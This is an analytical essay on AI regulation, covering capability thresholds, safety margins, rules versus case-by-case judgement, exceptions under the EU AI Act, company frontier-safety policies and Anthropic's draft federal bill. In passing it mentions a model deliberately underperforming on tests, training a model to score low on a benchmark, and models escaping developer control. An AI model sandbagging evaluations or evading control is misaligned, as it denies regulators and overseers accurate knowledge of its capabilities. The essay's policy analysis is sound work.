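A model's added risk depends on what an attacker can already obtain. Fable 5 is available to the public, but if its classifiers work, its most dangerous biological and cyber abilities are not. An open-weight model of equal ability would add a great deal of risk without advancing the frontier. Calling it a follower of an existing model would obscure that it was the first to offer those abilities without restrictions.

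These estimates come from benchmarks, so they have the same weaknesses as other scores. If developers of open-weight models train more heavily on material that resembles public tests, the real delay is longer than estimated. An average can also hide an open-weight model's lead in one narrow skill. And a company that excuses each release by pointing to the previous one can add to the gradual buildup of risk that the Frontier Model Forum describes.

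### Adding a margin for error

Defenders of capability thresholds can reasonably reply to much of this that a rule does not need an exact score if, like METR's template for company policies, it places the cut-off well below the dangerous level and counts uncertainty against release. A poor measurement is often good enough for a model that is far from the cut-off. For example, METR could reach a conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol without a reliable time horizon because its other evidence suggested that the model was well short of automating AI research.

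Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it succeeds in 60% of attempts at a simulated attack. A regulator sets the cut-off at 45%, to allow for users who get better results from the model than the testers did. The developer may release the model without further safeguards only if the whole 95% confidence interval for its success rate lies below 45%.

Suppose a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts. Its measured success rate is 30%, but the confidence interval runs from about 11% to 60%, so the developer has not shown that the model is below the threshold. If the model succeeds in 30 of 100 attempts, the interval narrows to between 22% and 40%, and the model passes. Counting uncertainty against release therefore gives the developer a reason to pay for better tests. If the regulator instead had to prove that the model was above the threshold, the developer would benefit from testing as little as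 possible.

The margin can be very large. METR's highest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 24 times its lowest. AISI calculates from METR's data that time horizons on software tasks, measured at an 80% success rate, have doubled about every 4.2 months. If the 50% horizon grows at a similar rate, a factor of 24 corresponds to about 19 months of progress. A regulator who wanted a margin that wide would have to set the cut-off at a level that models reach about a year and a half before the dangerous one. That may be acceptable if crossing the cut-off leads to a closer examination, but it would be hard to defend if crossing it stopped a release, since nearly all the models stopped at first would be harmless.

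A safety margin cannot correct a test that measures the wrong thing. If novices fail mainly because they cannot handle cells properly, lowering the cut-off on a written biology test from 60% to 40% will flag more models, but the test will be no better at measuring whether a model helps novices handle cells. A margin also cannot correct for a model that deliberately performs badly, because its true ability could be any distance above its score.

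A margin also shrinks after release, as users find better harnesses and spend more on computation. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that findings list the assumptions they depend on and expire when one of those assumptions no longer holds. For the invented attack test, the assumptions could include the harness, the token budget and the model version, and the developer would have to test again if any of them changed.

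## When a fixed line is better than case-by-case judgement

A safety margin stops more dangerous models, but it also holds back more harmless ones. A regulator could try to reduce both errors by judging each model separately, or by letting a developer argue that the threshold is wrong for its model. Legal theorists have long debated whether such flexibility is worth having, mostly in matters such as speed limits and prison sentences.

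### The cost of deciding in advance

Kaplow asks when it is cheapest to work out what the law requires in a particular situation. Lawmakers who write a rule do most of this work once, before anyone acts. Under a standard, each developer has to do it when planning a release, and a regulator or court has to do it again afterwards. Kaplow therefore expects rules to cost more than standards to write, but less to interpret and apply.

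Which is cheaper overall depends largely on how often the question comes up. Suppose a detailed rule on testing for cyberattack capabilities costs $10 million to write and $100,000 to apply to each release. A standard that requires "adequate testing" costs $2 million to write but $500,000 per release, because lawyers and engineers argue about its meaning every time. After *n* releases, the totals in millions of dollars are:

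rule = 10 + 0.1*n*

standard = 2 + 0.5*n*

A fixed line and case-by-case judgement cost the same at 20 releases, after which the fixed line is cheaper. A speed limit passes 20 uses almost at once because millions of drivers need to know the limit every day. There have been far fewer frontier AI releases, but the number will pass 20 by 2027 if the projections that Crowell & Moring cite for models above 10^26 operations are right.

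The rule also has to last long enough to recover the cost of writing it. If testing methods change so quickly that the regulator must rewrite the rule every year, only one year's releases count towards that. At the projected rates, a rule rewritten every year would roughly break even in 2027 and save money after that.

Kaplow's other argument is that people are more likely to comply with a law if they can easily find out what it requires before they act. A developer can compare its planned compute with 10^26 in an afternoon. To learn whether its model will "pose an unreasonable risk", it has to predict what a regulator will think a year later. A cautious company may then pay for safeguards that nobody would have required, while a bold one releases the model anyway. *From Principles to Rules* points out that the harm could exceed what a developer is able to pay in compensation, so the threat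 of a later penalty may not deter the bold company enough.

Kaplow distinguishes how detailed a rule is from when its content is decided, which suggests that rules are often compared unfairly with case-by-case judgement when they are criticised for catching the wrong cases. A regulator that judged every model individually, but looked only at its training compute, would make the same mistakes as a compute threshold. Much of the benefit that people attribute to judgement comes from using more information, and a rule can use more information too if its drafters know in advance which information will matter. For frontier AI they often don't, which seems a better argument for judgement than the general complaint that rules are crude.

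### Why a rule binds when it gives the wrong answer

In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer gives the example of a restaurant that bars dogs because they annoy the customers. The rule keeps out a quiet, well-trained dog and lets in a person who shouts. If the doorman admits every dog he expects to behave well, he is applying the rule's purpose directly, and the rule itself no longer affects what happens. In Schauer's account, a rule binds only if it gives people a reason to follow it even when doing so does not serve its purpose.

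A binding threshold will therefore produce some bad results. If the regulator allows the release of every flagged model it believes is harmless, the threshold only determines which models it examines. That may be all lawmakers want, as it is for Heim and Koessler. But if they also want the threshold to restrain the regulator, it has to block some models that the regulator considers safe.

Lawmakers might want a fixed line because the regulator could be mistaken, overworked or under pressure from a company with billions of dollars at stake. Schauer similarly argues that rules save decision-makers time, let other people rely on the result and limit the power of officials whose judgement may be poor. He is sceptical of the more familiar argument that rules are fair because they treat like cases alike, since they also treat unlike cases alike. A ban on dogs, for example, excludes a quiet dog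 as well as one that bites.

Schauer thinks that exceptionally strong reasons can justify breaking a rule, though ordinary ones cannot. Matching a competitor would be only an ordinary reason for a developer to release a flagged model a month early, but responding to an epidemic might be a strong enough reason to offer it to a few vetted laboratories.

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, listed the ways rules go wrong in *Problems with Rules* (1995). A sensible rule may become foolish in circumstances lawmakers could not foresee. A rule's neutral wording can hide a bias against some group. Because everyone knows exactly what a rule forbids, people can do something equally harmful that it does not mention. Anyone the rule treats badly has no chance to explain why their case is different.

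Sunstein also warns that strict rules can lead people to hide their use of discretion. American states once made the death penalty mandatory for certain crimes, partly to make sentences more consistent. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, recount that many juries responded by refusing to convict murderers. The jurors still made exceptions, but had to disguise them as findings about guilt.

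Something similar could happen with a strict capability threshold. If a testing team was sure its model was harmless but had no way to request an exception, it might choose the test harness that gave the lower score. Readers of the test report would see only that the model was below the threshold. An open exception would at least leave a record that someone could check.

Sunstein still accepts that rules can limit bias and help officials resist pressure, and he does not prefer judgement in general. An official can more easily refuse a powerful company by saying that the law leaves no choice than by defending a personal opinion.

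### Moving from principles to rules

In *From Principles to Rules*, Jonas Schuett and four colleagues recommend that governments begin regulating frontier AI mostly with principles, such as a duty to keep the risks from a model at an acceptable level. Regulators and independent experts would closely monitor how companies fulfil that duty, and governments would urgently hire people who can judge whether companies have done enough. Rules would gradually replace many principles as good practices emerge and regulators gain experience.

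Schuett and colleagues assume that the risks of frontier AI are poorly understood and change quickly, and that many safety practices are still new. A government that required one testing method now could easily write a bad method into law. Developers employ many of the leading safety researchers, so they are in the best position to invent better methods, but they have little reason to do so if the law already requires a particular one. Regulators know less than the companies, but they can judge a company's safety plan more easily than they could write one.

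The proposal also assumes that frontier developers are few and rich enough to cope with legal uncertainty. A start-up might abandon a product because its lawyers could not say what "acceptable risk" meant, but a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can hire more lawyers or ask the regulator.

Schuett and colleagues do not trust companies to interpret the principles on their own, since companies' commercial interests differ from the public's. But they are unsure whether this is a reason to prefer principles or rules, because a company can read a vague principle in its own favour and can also satisfy the letter of a precise rule while defeating its aim. They propose close oversight, possibly with regulators working permanently in the developers' offices.

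Lawmakers choose the level of detail separately for each requirement. They can already list the kinds of information that a developer must report. A duty to have a policy with capability thresholds should remain general for now, because experts disagree about which safeguards suit which capabilities. Where a number is necessary, it also matters who sets it, because amending a statute usually takes longer than changing a regulation.

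American nuclear regulation developed in the opposite direction. It began with detailed requirements and became more principle-based from the 1990s, after the requirements had proved burdensome and failed to prevent major accidents such as Three Mile Island. Schuett and colleagues note that the US military developed nuclear technology first, so the early regulators knew more than the industry, whereas AI companies know more than their regulators.

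The proposal's weak point is that it relies most on expert regulators in the early years, when governments have the fewest. Without them, a principle leaves the decision to the company that wants to release the model. The proposal also assumes that only a handful of companies are involved, which will become less plausible if the number of frontier models grows as projected. Schuett and colleagues accept that relying more on rules may be preferable where their assumptions fail, so the move towards rules may need to begin before regulators have finished learning.

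### An example with 100 models

Suppose, using invented figures, that developers finish 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous. A threshold flags 8 of the dangerous models and 18 harmless ones, and the law holds back all 26. Developers release the other 74, including 2 dangerous ones. Society loses 100 units on average from each dangerous model released, 2 from each harmless one held back, and 0.5 from each review.

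The threshold alone costs 236 units, made up of 200 for the two missed dangers and 36 for the 18 wrongful holds.

Now suppose that developers may apply for release and that all 26 do so. Reviewers free 80% of the harmless models, which leaves an average of 3.6 wrongly held. They also mistakenly free a share *q* of the 8 dangerous ones. The total cost is:

200 + (3.6 × 2) + (26 × 0.5) + (8 × *q* × 100) = 220.2 + 800*q*

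With perfect reviewers, the exceptions save 15.8 units. The saving disappears when *q* reaches 15.8/800, or about 2%.

| Procedure | Dangerous models released | Harmless models held | Reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold alone | 200 | 36 | 0 | 236 |
| Flagged models may apply, reviewers free no dangerous ones | 200 | 7.2 | 13 | 220.2 |
| Flagged models may apply, reviewers free 5% of dangerous ones | 240 | 7.2 | 13 | 260.2 |
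| As in the row above, and ten referrals catch one missed danger | 140 | 7.2 | 18 | 165.2 |

A 2% limit would be very hard to verify. A regulator would need to see reviewers judge about 150 dangerous models without a mistake to be 95% confident that they let through fewer than 2% of such models. In this example, developers would have to finish nearly 1,900 models to produce 150 dangerous ones, and the regulator would have to find out afterwards which ones had been dangerous.

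Sending unflagged models to the reviewers does much more good. If a scientific panel or a whistleblower refers ten of the 74, and the reviewers catch one of the two dangerous models, the reviews add 5 units of loss and prevent 100, a net saving of 95. If the reviewers also wrongly held 20% of the other nine, the saving would fall only to 91.4. Even ten models picked at random would include 0.27 dangerous ones on average, so reviewing them would save about 22 units before any wrongful holds, if the reviewers recognised the danger.

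These results assume, for simplicity, that each dangerous model does the same average harm however many others are already available, that every developer of a flagged model applies, and that the reviewers are equally accurate throughout. They also count a wrongful hold as a loss of only 2 units, which is so low that banning all 100 models would produce a total loss of 180, less than the threshold does.

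Suppose a wrongful hold causes a loss of 10 units instead, perhaps because the harmless models would have helped doctors or found flaws in software. The total loss is then 380 with the threshold alone and 249 + 800*q* with applications. Exceptions now reduce the total loss as long as reviewers exempt fewer than about 16% of the dangerous models, compared with 2% before. The case for leniency therefore depends heavily on the loss from delay, which developers know better than regulators and have a reason to exaggerate.

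A regulator could also drop the threshold and review all 100 models. At the original costs, and with reviewers freeing 5% of the dangerous models, the total would be 136 units, lower than any total in the table, because the reviewers would also see the two dangerous models that the threshold misses. But if each careful review cost 2 units instead of 0.5, the total would be 236, the same as with the threshold alone, even if the reviewers never freed a dangerous model. A fixed line is most useful where careful reviews are expensive or reviewers often make mistakes. The eight-week laboratory trial with novices gives some idea of how expensive a good review can be.

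### Similar models on opposite sides of the line

The danger a model poses usually rises gradually with its capability, but a threshold changes its legal treatment all at once. If the cut-off is a 45% success rate at a simulated attack, a developer may release a model that scores 44% but not one that scores 46%. The model at 46% gets the same treatment as one at 90%, although its score is much closer to 44%.

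The incentive to stay just below a threshold depends on what crossing it requires. Few developers would redesign a model to avoid a short report, but a ban on release would give them a strong reason to do so. French labour law creates a similar incentive by adding many duties when a firm reaches 50 employees, and the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen reported in 2016 that an unusual number of firms stayed just under that size. There is little evidence of AI developers doing the same, perhaps because their present duties are light compared with the value of a frontier model.

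Lawmakers sometimes want developers to keep their models below the line. A developer could remove papers on dangerous viruses from its training data so that the model scores lower on a biology test. If the model then knows less about making weapons, the threshold has worked. But if the developer only trains the model to score badly on the test, the danger remains. *From Principles to Rules* cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal as an example of gaming a rule. The company's diesel cars contained software that recognised an official test and reduced emissions while it lasted. The closer a test is to the real harm, the more likely it is that the easiest way to stay below the threshold is to make the model safer.

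Replacing the cut-off with a standard would make the line harder to find, but the regulator would still allow one model and stop another very similar one. Cautious developers would stay well away from the likely boundary, and others would gamble on a favourable decision. Smaller steps work better. If a model at 46% needed only closer monitoring and one at 70% needed strict access limits, a small difference in scores would have smaller consequences, and developers would gain less by avoiding each step. But more steps mean more cut-offs to argue about, and tests that cannot distinguish 44% from 46% may be too imprecise to support them.

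### A right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan argue that individuals should sometimes have a right to be an exception to rules that computers derive from data, such as a score that predicts whether someone will repay a loan. Every such rule fits some people badly, and a lender can't know in advance who they are, or it would already have corrected the rule. High accuracy doesn't help these people, because accuracy is an average over everyone. A popular hiring algorithm can also reject the same person at every employer that uses it, whereas human employers make different mistakes, so one may hire someone another overlooked.

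Cen and Raghavan conclude that a decision-maker should not presume that a rule suits the person it is applied to. Before doing serious harm, the decision-maker should ask how well the rule accounts for that person's circumstances and how much uncertainty remains. The greater the harm, the more certain the decision-maker has to be. Better information removes some uncertainty but not all. They give the extreme example of confining a newborn for life because of a prediction that the child will commit murder. No information available at birth could justify this, because so much of what will shape the child's life has yet to happen.

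The right is narrower than its name suggests. People cannot escape a decision simply by calling themselves exceptions, and a careful decision may respect the right even if it turns out to be wrong. But a judge who sentenced people by tossing a coin would violate the right even when the result was correct.

A frontier model built for vaccine research might score high on a biology benchmark because its work requires that knowledge, and every regulator that used the benchmark would flag it. More testing can reduce uncertainty about what the model can do, but it cannot establish who will try to misuse the model after release.

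Cen and Raghavan base the right on human dignity, particularly the respect owed to each person as an individual. They compare it with the US Supreme Court's decision in *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), which rejected mandatory death sentences because a court must consider the offender's character and the circumstances of the crime. A company that has to delay a product has no comparable claim. It may well deserve reasons and an appeal, but on the ordinary ground that officials should use their powers fairly.

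The harm also falls on different people. In a sentencing or loan decision, the person who asks for an exception suffers most if it is wrongly refused. When a regulator wrongly exempts a dangerous model, most of the victims are people outside the company that developed it. Cen and Raghavan say that a decision-maker who remains too uncertain should choose the less harmful option. That usually means leniency for a defendant facing a severe sentence, but it usually means holding back a model that may help someone build a weapon.

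A defendant can rarely examine the algorithm that produced a risk score, which is a reason to place the burden of proof on the decision-maker. Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court sentenced with the help of such a score, could not find out how it worked because the method was a trade secret. With a frontier model, the developer asking for an exception has the weights, the training records and the staff who built it, while the regulator sees what the developer provides. The developer can also run more tests or change the model, whereas a defendant cannot change the past. It therefore seems reasonable to ask the developer to prove that it should get the exception.

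The procedure that Cen and Raghavan adapt from American employment discrimination law for challenging a decision could still be useful, because it does not depend on dignity. The vaccine developer would first show that the benchmark took too little account of its model's design or of the uncertainty in the result. The regulator could reply that a better assessment would cost too much or endanger other people. The developer could then propose an alternative that avoids both problems, such as a trial with access limited to a few laboratories.

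Members of the public are the people who most resemble the individuals in Cen and Raghavan's argument for a right to be an exception. They can't inspect a model or opt out of the consequences of its release. If a regulator should not presume that a generally accurate rule fits a case where an error would do grave harm, it should not presume that every model below the threshold is safe. The argument therefore supports examining some models below the threshold more strongly than it supports releasing models above it.

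## Exceptions in AI laws and company policies

The EU's AI Act sets out a formal procedure for treating a model less or more strictly than its threshold would normally require. AI companies also make exceptions to the usual requirements of their own policies. Some have added safeguards before their tests showed a need for them, and some reserve the right to relax safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model with weaker ones.

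### The EU procedure

Articles 51 and 52 of the Act contain the procedure, and Annex XIII lists the criteria for moving a model up.

| Step | Who starts it | What they have to show | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | The provider | That the model meets the condition for the higher tier | Within two weeks of meeting it, or of learning that the model will |
| Rebuttal | The provider | That the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk | Together with the notification |
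| Designation | The Commission, alone or after an alert from the scientific panel | That the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models in the tier | At any time |
| Reassessment | The provider of a designated model | Objective, detailed and new reasons | At the earliest six months after the designation or the last refusal |
| New threshold | The Commission | That the old one no longer reflects the state of the art | Takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, which either can extend by three |

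A model belongs in the higher tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption that it has these capabilities.

The provider must notify the Commission early. According to the Act's recitals, it should know before training ends that a model will exceed the threshold, so a developer that commits to a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP seems to have two weeks from then to notify, possibly months before there is a finished model to test. If the developer doesn't notify the Commission and the Commission finds out, it may designate the model anyway.

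The early deadline makes a rebuttal harder because the provider submits its arguments with the notification, when its best evidence may be a forecast based on smaller models. The provider also has the burden of proof. Its arguments must be "sufficiently substantiated", and the Commission has to reject them if the provider fails to demonstrate that the model poses no systemic risk. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. Since Article 51 classifies a model as soon as it meets the condition, the provider appears to have all the duties of the higher tier while it waits.

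Article 52 requires that the absence of risk be due to the model's "specific characteristics", but does not list the facts that count in a rebuttal. The definition of high-impact capabilities suggests that the most promising argument is a comparison with the best models. For example, a provider that trained a model with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP when the leading models used 50 times as much might show that its model scores far below them on tests of programming, biology and cyberattacks.

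An argument based on safeguards seems weaker, because limits on access are characteristics of the release, not of the model, and the provider could lift them as soon as it won its case. Showing that a competitor already offers an equally capable model does not help a provider either. If the competitor's model is among the most advanced, matching it is what puts the provider's model in the higher tier.

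### Moving a model up, and out again

The Commission has to justify an upward departure. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises on the Act. The panel has to give its reasons and describe the relevant facts, but the Commission doesn't have to act on the alert.

Annex XIII lists seven criteria: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute (or its cost, duration or energy use), the kinds of input and output, results on benchmarks and other evaluations, reach in the EU market, and the number of registered end users. The evaluations should consider how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use. The only numerical threshold is for reach, which the Commission presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the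 model. The annex doesn't assign weights to the criteria, so designating a model requires judgement, as applying a standard does.

The criteria are broad enough to cover many of the models that a compute threshold misses. A small model distilled from a much larger one could qualify based on its test results, and a widely used model could qualify based on its reach. But someone would have to notice the model first, and neither the Commission nor the panel has to search for such models on a schedule. Designation cannot cover narrow scientific models, because they are not general-purpose, even though Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a type of input.

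A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months. The Commission must take the request into account but may decline to reassess. Providers should often have new reasons to ask, because the tier is defined by comparison with the most advanced models, which can change a great deal in six months. The paragraph on reassessment does not cover a provider whose rebuttal the Commission rejected, but it does not prevent that provider from sending new evidence.

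If many providers could make the same successful argument, changing the threshold would be simpler than hearing each of them. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, for example because algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators, so it could make the trigger depend less on compute without a new law.

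There appears to be no public record of the Commission accepting or rejecting a rebuttal, or designating a model below the threshold, so nobody outside the Commission can say how much evidence would be enough. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of the models in the higher tier, but not its reasons for leaving a model out. If a provider's rebuttal succeeded, the public might see only that its model was not on the list, which would also be true if the provider had never notified the Commission.

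### Adding safeguards before the evidence is complete

Companies have publicly assigned models a higher risk level than the evidence clearly supported. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, as High for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice, which is its threshold for High. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High for cyberattacks because it could not rule out the capability.

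Anthropic made a similar decision in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), against weapons misuse and theft of the weights. In one of its trials, people drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons, and those who could use Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed its threshold, but it judged the result too close to the threshold to rule that out. It released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day without the extra protections.

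Anthropic's decision followed its own default: under its policy at the time, the company had to act as if a model had crossed a threshold when it could not show otherwise. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for models that reach a given capability level. OpenAI applied those safeguards without finding that its model had reached that level, which went further than the text strictly required.

None of these decisions stopped a release. A company that wants certainty may need to run a trial for weeks, while one that adds the safeguards can release its model immediately. Adding them can therefore suit the company commercially, but it is also a reasonable response to an uncertain result. If the model turns out to be harmless, the main downside is that some legitimate users, such as virologists, had questions blocked for a few months. The company can then remove the safeguards, whereas adding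 them to a model that people had already downloaded would be much harder.

The practice makes the levels harder to interpret. "High" can mean that tests found a dangerous capability or that they failed to rule one out, so a regulator comparing two companies' High models might be comparing a demonstrated danger with a suspected one. OpenAI and Anthropic both stated which case applied. If companies treat every new flagship model as High, the level will also stop distinguishing between models, and the public will learn more from how well the safeguards work than from the level.

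### Relaxing requirements when a competitor does not follow them

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also lets the company reduce the safeguards it requires for a type of danger if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in the same area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and conclude that reducing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are more protective. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any use of the clause.

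The condition about overall risk may be harder to meet than it first appears. Suppose a competitor's classifiers block 80% of dangerous requests, OpenAI's block 99%, and OpenAI wants to relax its own to 90%. An attacker who tries both models gets help unless both block the request. If the two systems make unrelated mistakes, the chance of getting help is:

before: 1 − (0.80 × 0.99) = 20.8%

after: 1 − (0.80 × 0.90) = 28%

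OpenAI would still be more protective than its competitor, but the attacker's chances would have risen by about a third. If the competitor's model already answered every request that OpenAI's would answer, the attacker's chance would stay at 20%. OpenAI would therefore need to test both models on the same requests to know whether it met the condition.

Anthropic's policy once had a similar clause. From October 2024, the clause allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. If it lowered its safeguards, the company would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

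In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its 2023 pledge to pause the development of more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued. It also committed to publishing safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

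Anthropic's change applies all the time, whereas OpenAI's clause applies only after a specific event and requires the company to announce that it is using it. Amodei has said, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic's change also makes a required pause unlikely. A company can still pause without a pledge. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety.

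Meta also compares its models with other developers', but for a different purpose. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta picks a "reference class" of comparable models for each new frontier model, drawing on both its own models and those available elsewhere. It chooses them based on expected capabilities, compute, intended uses and the planned form of release. It then tests the reference models to anticipate risks, choose evaluations and judge which safeguards might work. Meta also uses evidence from other models, including incident reports, in its final assessment of the risk that remains with the safeguards in place.

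The availability of a similar model does not automatically lower any requirement in this process. Meta now asks whether its model would "substantially contribute" to a scenario that could end in catastrophe. In its first framework, published in February 2025, Meta asked whether the model would *uniquely* enable such a scenario, so the availability of an equally helpful model elsewhere could have been enough to answer no. That argument is weaker under the new wording.

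The choice of reference class still affects the result, because a model looks less alarming beside strong models than beside weak ones. Meta promises to publish the reference results in its report on each release, which should help outsiders notice if it chose a class that makes its model look safer. Two executives, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, assign the model's risk level before safeguards. Either may then approve the release or require more tests or safeguards, although the director's approvals need the Chief AI Officer's consent. Meta has no fixed set of evaluations, so much depends on the executives' judgement.

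### Companies as judges of their own exceptions

The strongest reason for a competitor clause is that restraint by one company may achieve little. If attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, stricter safeguards inconvenience ordinary users without protecting anyone. A careful company that falls behind also loses influence. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts responsible practices and its rivals copy them to attract employees and customers. Amodei thinks this works best for the leading company, but admits that being ahead also accelerates the field.

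Writing an exception into a policy is also more honest than making an absolute promise that the company would abandon under pressure. OpenAI has told the public in advance what would make it relax its safeguards and what conditions it would have to meet. If it relaxed them without meeting those conditions, critics could cite the policy.

The company that wants the exception also decides whether it qualifies. OpenAI would determine whether a competitor's model is dangerous, whether the competitor's safeguards are worse and whether the total risk would grow. It has only partial information about its competitors and a financial interest in the answer. If several companies adopt such exceptions, each can lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer.

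Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks more broadly whether the industry should police itself at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower pace. He expects technology to develop in whatever direction is profitable unless regulation changes the incentives.

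A critical post on a software engineer's blog, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, points out that Anthropic is the only source for the original and new dates of its six-week training delay, and that it alone decides when the safety work is good enough. The post adds that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share-offering prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. That disclosure makes it likely that Anthropic did move its training run, but it doesn't help outsiders judge whether the added safety work was sufficient.

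Amodei accepts much of this objection. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he considers self-regulation inadequate because a single company that ignores the rules could endanger the public, and that he wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposes that such a law cover only models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and only if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The spending test would cover wealthy laboratories without sales, which the state laws' revenue tests leave out.

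These numbers determine which developers the law covers, but the decision about a particular model would depend on an assessment. In an essay also called *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the arrangement to aircraft certification. A qualified outside body would test each covered model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release if it found the risk unacceptable, but the law would have to protect companies from arbitrary decisions and political favouritism.

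Anthropic later shared a draft bill with members of Congress. Politico obtained the text, and the company confirmed it was circulating it. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans and reports, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer and its models. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to report it within 72 hours.

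The government could then block the release or use of the model only if there were a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Automated AI research, one of the four dangers in the June proposal, is not on this list.

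Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., for an order to stop the model. No other federal agency could halt the model's development, deployment or internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. The government would therefore have to persuade a judge that the model is too dangerous to release, whereas in an EU rebuttal the provider of a model above the threshold has to persuade the Commission that it is safe enough to leave the higher tier.

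The figures of $1 billion and 50 people come from California's SB 53, where they help define the catastrophic risks that developers must assess and report. The draft uses them as the threshold for any government intervention. A high threshold is reasonable in a reporting law because it spares companies paperwork about minor harms, but in a law on blocking releases it also determines how much danger the public has to accept.

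A cyberattack could reach the damage figure. The US government estimated that NotPetya, a destructive program that spread around the world in 2017, caused about $10 billion in damage. Imminence may be harder to show. A model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of helping someone kill a million people over the next few years has an expected toll of 1,000 deaths, 20 times the bill's figure, but a judge might not consider the danger imminent. Tests of frontier models usually produce this kind of evidence, since they measure what a model can do and seldom identify an attacker who is about to use it.

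Supporters could answer that a power to stop a company's main product should be hard to use. A judge has no stake in the company's success and less reason than a political appointee to punish a critic of the government. A court also has to hear both sides and usually explains its decision. But a hearing takes time, and an order would come too late if the developer had already published the model's weights.

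Companies could pay evaluators directly as long as the fee did not depend on the findings. That removes the most direct incentive to report favorable findings, but if companies can also choose their evaluator, they may prefer one with a record of lenient evaluations.

The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes that the bill sets a high bar and was written by a company it would regulate. It contrasts the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Anthropic's draft would also replace some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In June, the company opposed replacing state rules unless the federal law was at least as strong as the company's own framework.

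### Amodei's proposals of November 2026

Amodei's essay of November 30 goes well beyond the draft bill. It outlines five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and a general way to control the pace of frontier AI development.

| | Draft bill | Essay of November 30 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government could stop | Release or use of a model | Release, training and internal use |
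| Grounds | Foreseeable, near-term risk above $1 billion or 50 people killed or seriously injured | Unacceptable risk, or a capability threshold crossed without matching safety and security |
| Who decides | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Regulators, under a defined administrative process |
| State laws | Overrides some of them | Leaves states free to go further in most areas |

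Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter on the AI industry, considers this close to a licence to train, because an agency could prevent a company from building a model even without an imminent risk. Companies would have to assess a frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally, since someone could steal it or it could misbehave before release. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test it. Other evaluators would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors do. They could check claims that outsiders currently have to take on trust, such as when a training run started.

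In September, Amodei suggested slowing frontier AI development by either limiting the compute that companies use for research into new capabilities or blocking models that reach a capability threshold without corresponding improvements in safety and security. He now prefers the threshold because it rewards safety. A company that reaches it can continue once its safeguards are good enough, whereas a company under a compute limit gains nothing by improving its safeguards.

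The threshold would work much like the two-stage company policies that the Frontier Model Forum describes, except that a public agency would set the levels and could stop training as well as release. Diario TI reports that the essay gives no values for these levels. Developers would not know what they had to achieve until an agency set them. Amodei wants a defined process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, which suggests that a developer should at least learn the reasons for a refusal.

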